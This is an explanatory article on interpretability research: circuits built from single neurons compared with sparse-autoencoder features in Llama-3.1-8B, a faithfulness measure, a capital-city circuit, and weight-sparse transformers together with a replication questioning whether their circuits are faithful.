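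The study, led by researchers at the non-profit laboratory Transluce, compared autoencoder features with the units of Llama-3.1-8B. In one test, the model had to choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb belongs to the athlete and not to the managers. The researchers looked for a circuit, a small set of units or features that accounts for the choice. They kept the circuit and fixed everything else of the same kind at its average activation, then computed

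faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_model − m_none),

where m is how much higher the right form scores than the wrong one. The subscripts refer to runs with only the circuit working, with nothing working and with the whole model working. If these values are 3.8, 0 and 4, faithfulness is 0.95. The researchers also deleted the circuit and kept everything else, which should leave almost nothing of the preference. The tests thus cover both whether the circuit is enough and whether the model needs it.

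About 200 units gave nearly perfect results on both tests, as few as the best autoencoder circuits needed. A unit counted separately at each position in the sentence, so these were 200 out of well over a million. Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because they used a feed-forward layer's output, where the contributions of all its units are already added together, instead of the units' own activations. Using the activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The argument about cut-offs would predict this, since the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately but not on each number in the output. A better estimate of each unit's influence closed the remaining gap with autoencoders.

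Arora and colleagues also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 influential units for this question and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. One unit in the "say a capital" group had an effect across all 50 questions in the set. By scaling its activation between zero and twice its normal value, they could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. That range is far more moderate than the one used in Qwen2.5-7B, so the result is better evidence that the model normally uses the unit.

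These results do not mean that each concept has its own unit. The "Texas" group contained two units, and the single effective unit stands for a step in answering a question rather than a person or place. The researchers chose the 23 units partly because their descriptions made sense, and they acknowledge that a complete circuit still has too many units to interpret easily. But the result undermines the assumption that single units are useless for explaining a language model and that researchers must first train an autoencoder.

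### Training networks with fewer connections

Developers can train a network to have readable parts instead of searching for them in a finished one. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (OpenAI, 2025) describes transformers trained with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. This discourages spreading a concept across many units, because the next layer needs 100 connections to read a concept from 100 units but only one to read it from a dedicated unit.

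The researchers then removed every part that a simple task didn't need by fixing its activation at its average. The remaining circuits often contained units that matched natural concepts, with a few understandable connections between them. But networks with sparser weights were less capable. In the post announcing the work, the researchers don't expect to train the most advanced models this way. They hope to build a moderately sized model, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, that people can fully understand.

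*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a later replication, reproduces the main results on three language tasks but gives four lines of evidence that, even in these networks, the circuits work differently from the full network. The method for finding circuits searches for the smallest set of parts that can still perform the task, and that set may do so in a way the full network never uses. A readable unit in such a circuit could therefore be enough for the task once researchers remove everything else, yet deleting it from the intact network might have little effect.
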